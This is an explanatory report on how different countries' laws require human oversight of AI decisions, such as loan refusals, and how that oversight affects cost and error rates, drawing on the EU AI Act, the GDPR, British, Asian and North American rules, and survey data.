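# Human oversight requirements for AI across countries and their effects on efficiency

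## What human oversight is and how its cost is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the set of arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. For example, a bank's software might score a loan applicant and send a refusal by itself within seconds, or it might recommend the refusal and require a clerk to open the file and sign before the letter goes out. The applicant is refused in both cases, but in the second the clerk could have changed the decision, and the bank paid for the clerk's time.

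Governments differ over how much human oversight of AI to require. People who favour light rules argue that human sign-offs make AI slow and expensive, while those who favour heavy rules argue that sign-offs prevent errors that would cost more. Testing either claim requires defining "oversight" and "efficiency", because each term covers several things that can vary independently.

The loan refusal is also a standard example in law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning significant decisions about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part. Its preamble lists the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" among them (DSGVO-Portal, *GDPR Recital 71*). Even with loans, it is hard to tell which decisions are solely automated. Out-Law, a legal news service, describes a case in which a lender rejected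 someone based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing the score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human at the bank may therefore be involved too late to count as taking a meaningful part in the decision.

### Three forms of oversight

Prior approval, often called "human in the loop", requires a person to confirm each output before it takes effect. Supervision, or "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Review on request means that a person looks at a decision only after someone affected contests it.

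If the person overseeing loan decisions falls asleep, the letters go unsent under prior approval but keep going out under supervision. Baum and Laux call the approving human a gate and the supervising human a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. They think this placement obscures a difference in kind. The costs differ too, since approval takes staff time on every case, while one supervisor can in principle cover many.

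A single machine can combine different forms of human oversight. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could step in. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand.

Review on request is the cheapest form of oversight to run when few people complain. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the ICO classes the decision as solely automated. In words quoted by Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the recent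 change in British law as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right of challenge puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. This also makes review counts hard to interpret, because a bank that reviews very few decisions may have made few mistakes, or its customers may not know they can complain.

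Baum and Laux would reserve the term "human oversight" for supervision, because they see a person who must click "approve" as part of the process rather than a check on it. Policy documents mostly use the term more broadly.

### What a requirement can fix

A human oversight rule can specify which decisions it covers, who does the overseeing, when they do it, what authority they have, and how many staff each system must have. Two countries that both require human oversight may differ on all of these points.

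Whether oversight rules apply usually depends on the stakes. The ICO's guidance covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit, but normally not a film recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of "high-risk" systems. The ICO expects the person overseeing a system to have the training to understand its logic and limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, observes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that checking a credit score or a medical scan may take expertise in finance or radiology. Needing such expertise can make oversight more expensive, since an hour of a radiologist's time costs much more than an hour of a clerk's.

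The ICO wants a human involved before the organisation applies a decision, while it can still be changed. Occasional spot checks do not satisfy the ICO because they leave some decisions unchecked. The EDPS is more willing to consider sampling when there are many decisions, but it warns that the reviewer may find harm only after it has happened.

Staff can have formal authority to override an algorithm but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

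Staffing is the easiest of the five to calculate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. For example, 1,000 loan files a day that need six minutes each require 100 hours of reading. If the bank employs five clerks who can each read carefully for six hours a day, they have an average of 1.8 minutes per file, regardless of how thorough the review was meant to be under the rule.

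Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito limits this part of the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents or court filings; a hospital with a fixed caseload may well keep up.

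### The rule on paper and the check that takes place

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because almost any human presence satisfies their wording. An agency can add an employee who approves everything, which is known as rubber-stamping.

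Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many staff passed them on without proper review while working under targets that rewarded volume.

Rubber-stamping can also happen without a bad incentive, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions corrected wrong ones less often when correcting took extra work.

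Researchers usually measure errors of commission by asking people for their own answer, showing them a contrary answer from a machine, and counting how often they switch from right to wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with US military cadets and members of the public, found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a tissue measurement lay above a threshold, and they switched from right to wrong in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They changed sides 67 times in all, so more than half of the changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not change how often these errors occurred, but it made them larger.

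Rates of automation bias are much higher when researchers count only the cases in which the machine was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Any quoted rate of automation bias should therefore come with its denominator.

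A high rate of agreement between people and a machine does not by itself show that oversight is good or bad. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Good oversight could produce that rate if the recommendations were nearly always sound, but if they were often wrong, there was almost no oversight. A separate count of errors is needed to tell which was the case.

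### Layers of efficiency

The simplest measure of what oversight costs is staff minutes per case. Waiting time is a separate measure, since a file may sit for two days before someone spends four minutes signing it. A third measure, cases handled per day, is easy to misread because it doesn't show how closely reviewers looked or whether they ever changed a verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI-written software, where companies report large volumes of code passing human review.

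Another measure is speed of rollout, or how soon organisations start using a system. An unclear rule may slow rollout as much as a strict one. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 37% of UK business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because they found the regulation unclear.

Net efficiency is output per unit of total cost, counting staff time, delay and the cost of errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) explains why it can contradict the other layers. Two analysts use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more efficient, but someone else will have to deal with the wrong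 figures later.

Lijo's remedy is to report the break-even cost of an error. Suppose that dropping a check saves 18 minutes per case and lets through three more errors per hundred cases. Over a hundred cases:

- If each error takes 300 minutes to put right: 1,800 minutes saved, 900 lost, a net gain of 900.
- If each error takes 1,000 minutes to put right: 1,800 minutes saved, 3,000 lost, a net loss of 1,200.

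The break-even point is 600 minutes per error. Staff minutes per case improve by exactly the same amount on both lines.

Published speedups also shrink when review time is counted. OpenAI announced in 2025 that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that the GDPval paper reported a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times for GPT-5 when an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Automation bias can further inflate measured speedups. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error. A reviewer who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does can appear about 12 minutes faster per task, but uses 33.5 minutes more than a reviewer with accurate beliefs once the time lost to missed errors is included.

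A better tool for reviewers can make oversight faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display helped people checking an AI agent's work find errors faster and feel more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

Net efficiency depends on whose costs are counted, because the person harmed by an error is often not the one who saved time. Wrongly refusing a borrower may cost the bank almost nothing, so a process that is efficient for the bank can still be wasteful overall.

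### Why countries are hard to compare

If banks in a country without a sign-off rule process loans at half the cost of banks in a country with one, wages rather than the rule could explain the whole gap. A five-minute check costs €2.50 where clerks earn €30 an hour and €0.50 where they earn €6. Staffing before AI also affects how much the software saves. If two officers used to read every file, software that replaces one of them saves half the labour and still leaves a human in charge. If only one officer did, the same software may save very little until the law lets the bank approve loans without an officer.

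The review time a rule requires also depends on the technology. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all of a plain tool's output because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they had to check only 49%. Two countries with identical laws could therefore differ by a factor of two in review time because their firms bought different software.

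Enforcement and habit vary even within a country, so the text of a statute is a poor guide to what the organisations it covers do. In a government survey, 84% of British organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight, according to the ICO.

The choice of cases may be the most awkward problem. Firms tend to automate easy decisions first, so a low error rate among automated cases may reflect how easy they were. The ICO reports that in British finance, 62% of the uses that involve automated decisions are of low importance. British law counts a decision as automated only if no human is meaningfully involved, so many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", which leaves those systems out of the statistics on automated decisions.

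An ideal comparison would use one AI system and one task, randomly assign cases to teams working under different oversight rules, and have auditors count the errors without knowing which team handled each case. Even this would yield only averages, so a legislator could learn what sign-offs cost per hundred loans but not which loans need one. Lijo reanalysed a randomised study of AI use by experienced programmers, run by the evaluation group METR, and found that its 246 tasks fit a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. The share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

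Nobody assigns oversight laws to countries at random, so the evidence on their effects is indirect. Laboratory experiments hold the system and the task fixed and vary the human's role, but mistakes in them don't affect real applicants. Clinical trials randomise real patients, but they test hospital protocols rather than national laws. Robotaxi companies run similar vehicles under different staffing rules, though the streets differ between cities too. Public offices and banks have records of real errors, but usually nothing to compare them to.

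Simulations let researchers change the rule freely, but some of the results follow directly from the model's assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which models checks on US food aid, varies the time spent on each AI warning from 2.5 to 10 minutes. This changes the costs but not the set of errors that reviewers can correct, which the model assumes is fixed. The patent examiners who searched less when they had less time are a reason to doubt that assumption.

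Comparing one country before and after a change of law holds wages and institutions roughly constant. Britain made such a change on 5 February 2026, when it replaced a general prohibition on significant automated decisions with a more permissive regime. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions are not retroactive, so similar decisions made before and after that date fall under different rules. However, the software kept improving over the same months, and the ICO did not open its consultation on what the new regime requires until 31 March. Separating the effect of the law from the effect of better software would require a second country that did not change its rule.

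## What the laws of different countries require

None of the general AI or data protection laws compared here requires a person to approve everything an AI system does. Some require a human decision in narrow types of cases, and most let the organisation choose whether people approve decisions beforehand, supervise the system or review decisions on request. Rules for particular fields, such as driverless vehicles, medical AI and refusals of insurance claims, can be stricter.

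A law can require human involvement, as when a company that sorts job applicants with AI must have someone who can overrule it. If a law restricts only solely automated decisions, a company can also avoid the restriction by having a person take a meaningful part. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, identifies both functions in British law. It says that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that organisations must also carry it out to comply.

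If a law exempts decisions that involve a human, it encourages rubber-stamping. A law that requires human oversight can rule that out, but only if someone defines what counts as adequate oversight, which has taken the EU longer than it planned.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery in that category. Spam filters are not high-risk, so the Act does not require human oversight of them.

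Article 14 governs how providers build a high-risk system. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
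- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have considerable discretion. A provider of loan software could hold every refusal until a clerk confirms it, or send refusals immediately and let a supervisor pause the system. Article 14 requires neither design, but the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

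The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Employers must tell workers before using high-risk AI on them. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and does not set a number of staff or a minimum time per case. A bank that gives clerks 1.8 minutes to review a file that needs six might be in breach, but a court or regulator would have to interpret "support" as including enough time.

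Remote biometric identification is the only case where a reader can calculate the labour of oversight from the text of Article 14. The term means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a camera feed against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a stadium uses such a system to spot banned fans, where national law allows it, and gets 200 matches in one day. At one minute per check, two checks of each match take 400 minutes of staff time.

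EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. Most remote identification probably happens in these fields. Article 26 still generally requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, and it bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

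There is still no settled way for an inspector to establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether they use the button when they should requires an experiment, such as planting wrong outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide that goes through Article 14 of the EU AI Act paragraph by paragraph.

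Official technical standards were supposed to settle much of this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

#### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and many older summaries still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

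A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, even though this kind of software improves from month to month.

The same regulation weakened a general duty on staff training. Organisations must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be competent.

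Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay left those demands in place. That seems right for human oversight, because the duties in Article 14 are the same ones deployers were preparing for before the delay.

Once the duties apply, deployers that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Until then, nobody can observe the effect of complying with Article 14. If a study finds that European firms were slower to use AI in 2026, the cause may be their preparations for the rules, their fear of them, or something unrelated.

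### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

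A European lender can therefore lawfully either involve a person meaningfully in each decision, so that Article 22 does not apply, or automate decisions under one of the article's exceptions and offer human review on request.

The SCHUFA case closed off a third route, in which neither company takes responsibility for an automated decision. After a lender refused a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, the applicant asked the agency to explain the score and delete data they considered wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

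Under the Court of Justice's ruling of December 2023, the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not have the information the applicant was entitled to. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

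This makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores. If a lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score counts as a decision and SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions. The score may not count as a decision if the lender's clerks regularly approve people with low scores because of other evidence. Having a clerk merely pass the score along no longer protects SCHUFA or the lender. The court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores before it is no longer drawing strongly on them.

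In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and a decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the current wording, a lender that has always employed loan officers may struggle to argue that automation is necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

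The Commission does not seem to have persuaded the member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The 2018 wording applies until the institutions agree.

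### Britain

Britain has already loosened its rules more than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles that let most organisations make solely automated decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The law still prohibits, with some exceptions, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

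The bank from the previous section would need 100 hours a day to read all 1,000 of its loan files. If it reviewed only the decisions that applicants asked it to, and 3% of them asked, it would need ten hours, assuming each review takes 20 minutes because the reviewer has to hear the applicant's side. But a lender in the EU that can rely on the contract exception or on consent could run the same process with the same hours of review. The British reform mainly removes the need to find an exception and the legal uncertainty about whether it applies.

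The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and that they did not realise this or understand the safeguards it requires. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but it shows that a company's own description of its process is poor evidence of how much its staff take part.

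Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", as Computer Weekly reported.

In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. It said that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, draws on engineering to add that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, also points out that people can only contest a decision if they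 know that AI had a part in it.

The committee recommended a risk-based AI bill, official authorisation of high-risk systems before use, and an independent statutory oversight body. These recommendations have no legal force. If the government accepted them, Britain would have a light rule for automated decisions in general and a strict one for high-risk systems, roughly what the EU would have had under the Commission's proposal.

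### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has imposed binding duties on high-impact AI since 22 January 2026, an earlier start than the EU's. High-impact uses include loan screening, hiring, medical devices, energy and drinking water. Companies that develop such AI or offer products and services using it must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results, protect users, keep documents and arrange for "human management and supervision". The statute does not prescribe a form of supervision or list powers like those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

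The Act's penalties are small. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), and only for not telling users they are dealing with AI, not appointing a domestic representative, or disobeying a government order to stop or correct a violation. A company with no human supervision therefore faces a fine only after it has ignored an order. The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The penalties would have had little effect on how many reviewers a Korean bank chose to hire in 2026.

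Korea's privacy law may matter more to a person refused a loan. Since March 2024, people have been able to demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. If they refuse, the organisation must drop the decision or have a person process the case again. People cannot refuse decisions based on their consent, a contract or a specific law, so the right to refuse does not cover many ordinary loans.

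Japan has chosen not to make human oversight of AI a legal requirement. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, provides for a national strategy with which businesses are expected to cooperate. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice, but the Act contains no fines. Voluntary official guidelines recommend that businesses use human judgment where appropriate. Japan's privacy law also has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. A Japanese lender that refuses loans automatically breaks no general AI rule, although it remains liable under ordinary law for unlawful harm.

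China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a rule similar to the European one. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The same article forbids unreasonable price discrimination between customers. Fines for serious violations of the law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, a higher percentage than under the GDPR. However, Article 24 does not require a company to involve a person before anyone objects, and it does not specify who should decide the case after an objection.

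China has not yet passed a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article provides for research support, stronger ethical rules and risk monitoring, but does not create a right to a human decision.

### The United States and Canada

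The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI in private business, so the rules for companies depend on the state. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to keep human oversight of their own high-impact AI and to offer people a way to appeal.

California has the most precise definition of human involvement among the laws compared here. Regulations under its consumer privacy act apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A person's involvement takes a system outside the rules only if that person:

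- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

Businesses must comply by January 2027. Those whose systems still fall under the rules must notify people and usually let them opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Fines run to a few thousand dollars per violation, and each affected customer can count as a separate violation. Much loan data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it, so the most demanding American definition may do little for people who are refused loans.

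Colorado took a broader approach in a 2024 act that gave people the right to appeal adverse high-risk decisions and, where technically feasible, to have a person review them. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. AI laws in Texas and Illinois took effect in January 2026. The Texas law prohibits certain intentional abuses, and the Illinois law bars discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice. Neither creates a general right to have a person review a decision. In December 2025, a federal executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

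Canada's federal government has the clearest scale of human involvement, though only for itself. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, covers administrative decisions by federal departments. Before using a system, a department answers about a hundred questions on its purpose, data and likely effects. The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and the score determines one of four impact levels:

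- **Level I (up to 25%) and level II (26–50%):** effects are reversible and brief or short-term. The system may decide without direct human involvement.
- **Level III (51–75%) and level IV (76–100%):** effects are hard or impossible to reverse. People must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision.

Precautions can lower the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation and data quality checks, it deducts 15% from its raw score. A system with a raw score of 56% then scores 47.6% and drops from level III to level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The directive treats other safeguards as a partial substitute for human approval more explicitly than any of the other laws here. Departments score themselves, and one that wants to save staff time has a reason to score its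 systems too low. The main checks on this are peer review and publication of the results.

The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, revised it in June 2025 and gave existing systems a year to comply. It enforces the rules through internal management measures, not fines. The directive does not cover private companies, and a federal bill that would have regulated their high-impact AI lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Quebec's privacy law fills part of this gap by requiring organisations to disclose solely automated decisions and, on request, to let the person affected put their case to an employee who can review the outcome.

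### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules on the five things an oversight requirement can fix.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Who oversees | When | Authority | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Listed high-risk uses | People with competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Two for remote biometric identification; otherwise open |
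| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Someone at the organisation | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies | Must be able to change the decision | Open |
| UK Act of 2025 | As in the GDPR | Someone at the organisation | On request; before the decision for most uses of sensitive data | Must be able to change the decision | Open |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact uses | Open | Open | Open | Open |
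| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| China, Article 24 | Solely automated decisions with a major effect | Open | After the person refuses the decision | Open | Open |
| California regulations (from January 2027) | Significant decisions in five fields | Someone able to interpret the output | Before the decision, or on appeal | Make or change the decision | Open |
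| Canada's directive | Federal decisions at levels III and IV | A public official | Before the decision is final | Makes the final decision | Open |

The last column is nearly empty because the statutes do not specify staffing, apart from the two-person check, although staffing determines most of the cost. Two banks could comply with the same law while one gives its reviewers ten times as long per case as the other. A researcher who wants to know what these laws cost therefore has to measure staffing in each organisation.

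The countries differ more clearly in the column on timing. Canada's directive requires human involvement before any serious decision it covers takes effect. China's rule requires it only after someone objects, and the European and British rules allow the same in many cases. In principle, this difference should affect both cost and the number of errors that reach people, so it is more likely to explain differences in efficiency than the number of AI laws a country has.

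### Counting laws

Several indices nevertheless rank countries by their rules. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance first published in 2024, covers 138 countries and includes "human oversight and determination" among its 19 themes. For each theme, researchers in each country look for government frameworks, government actions and work by others, such as universities and civil society groups. They also note whether a framework is legally binding.

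This is a reasonable way to find out whether a government has addressed a subject, but it does not measure how often reviewers open a file, how long they spend on it or how many wrong outputs they correct. The first edition's evidence also ended in late 2023, before the AI Act became law and before Britain relaxed its rule.

An up-to-date count would have a similar problem. In late 2026 it would include the EU's Article 14, which no company has to comply with yet, and a South Korean supervision duty that the government is not enforcing with fines. A count can also understate oversight. Japanese companies may check AI output thoroughly by custom or for fear of embarrassment, and an index of laws would not measure this.

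### Why the rules differ

The European rule on automated decisions goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's conduct solely by automated profiling. The EU took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive. The rule was based on dignity, on the view that a person should not have to accept a machine's judgment of their character or prospects. Someone who holds this view can favour a human decision even if the human makes slightly more mistakes, so evidence about error rates doesn't refute it. But a clerk who approves everything doesn't seem to serve anyone's dignity, so supporters of the argument have as much reason as anyone to care whether people actually review the decisions.

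American law relies more on liability after harm has occurred. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and people can sue over discrimination whether a human or a program made the decision. In theory, the risk of liability leads a company to buy as much oversight as is worth having. If a check costs $4 per case and prevents one error in every thousand cases, it pays for itself when the average error would cost the company more than $4,000. The theory fails when people never learn that they were wronged or cannot afford to sue, because the company's expected cost is then far below the harm.

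Industrial policy is behind much of the recent change in these laws. Japan's act has "promotion" in its title, and South Korea's statute both supports the industry and imposes duties on it. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said that the Council's position on the EU's digital rules would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reports. Legislators have mostly acted on such claims about efficiency before anyone had measured the effect of the rules.

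None of these explanations fits every country. China adopted a right to refuse automated decisions, although it doesn't share Europe's tradition of individual rights against the state. Its rule applies to companies that the state has its own reasons to control. South Korea wants to lead in AI as much as Japan does, but it imposed duties and fines, and Japan imposed neither.

Some financial regulators doubt that rules should require a person to be involved in every AI decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. This view suits banking because a fraud filter may have to block a card payment in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person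 to review it, and British rules already make named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. These managers can set limits on a system, test it and switch it off without reviewing individual cases.

The AI Act applies the same idea in a limited way. Under Article 26, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met its duty to monitor a high-risk system, although it must still assign competent people to oversee it. This kind of accountability takes little work per decision and suits errors that show up in a bank's losses. Wrongly refused loans usually do not show up there, because the bank never learns that the borrower would have repaid. Holding a senior manager responsible does little to correct those errors unless the bank reviews a sample of refusals or the borrower complains.

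## How much human control people in different countries want and keep

Organisations may check AI output out of habit even where no law requires it. If people in some countries want more control over AI than people in others, this habit could explain part of any cost difference between those countries, and changing the law would not remove that part.

People in different countries answer questions about AI differently. It is much less clear that their answers reflect a wish for oversight, or that people act on those answers.

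### What people say they want

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey cited here. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, roughly 1,000 in each, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in human resources.

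Across all countries, 84% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust a system if it "allows for human intervention to correct, override, or challenge recommendations and output". Nearly every safeguard on the list got about as much support, so this is weak evidence that people particularly want human oversight. Monitoring a system's accuracy also got 84%, the right to keep one's data out of it got 86%, and the least popular safeguard, assurance by an independent third party, got 74%. These figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and respondents didn't have to weigh any safeguard against its drawbacks. Some people who like the idea of an override might not be willing to wait two extra days for a loan to get one.

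Another question made employees choose. It asked how managers should divide decisions about matters such as hiring, promotions and pay rises between people and AI:

| Division of the decision | Share who found it most acceptable |
|---|---|
| Entirely human | 14% |
| 75% human, 25% AI | 45% |
| Half and half | 29% |
| 25% human, 75% AI | 10% |
| Entirely AI | 2% |

Most employees want AI to help while people keep the larger share of control. The percentages don't correspond to any specific form of oversight, though. If software ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, one respondent could call that decision 75% human and another 25%.

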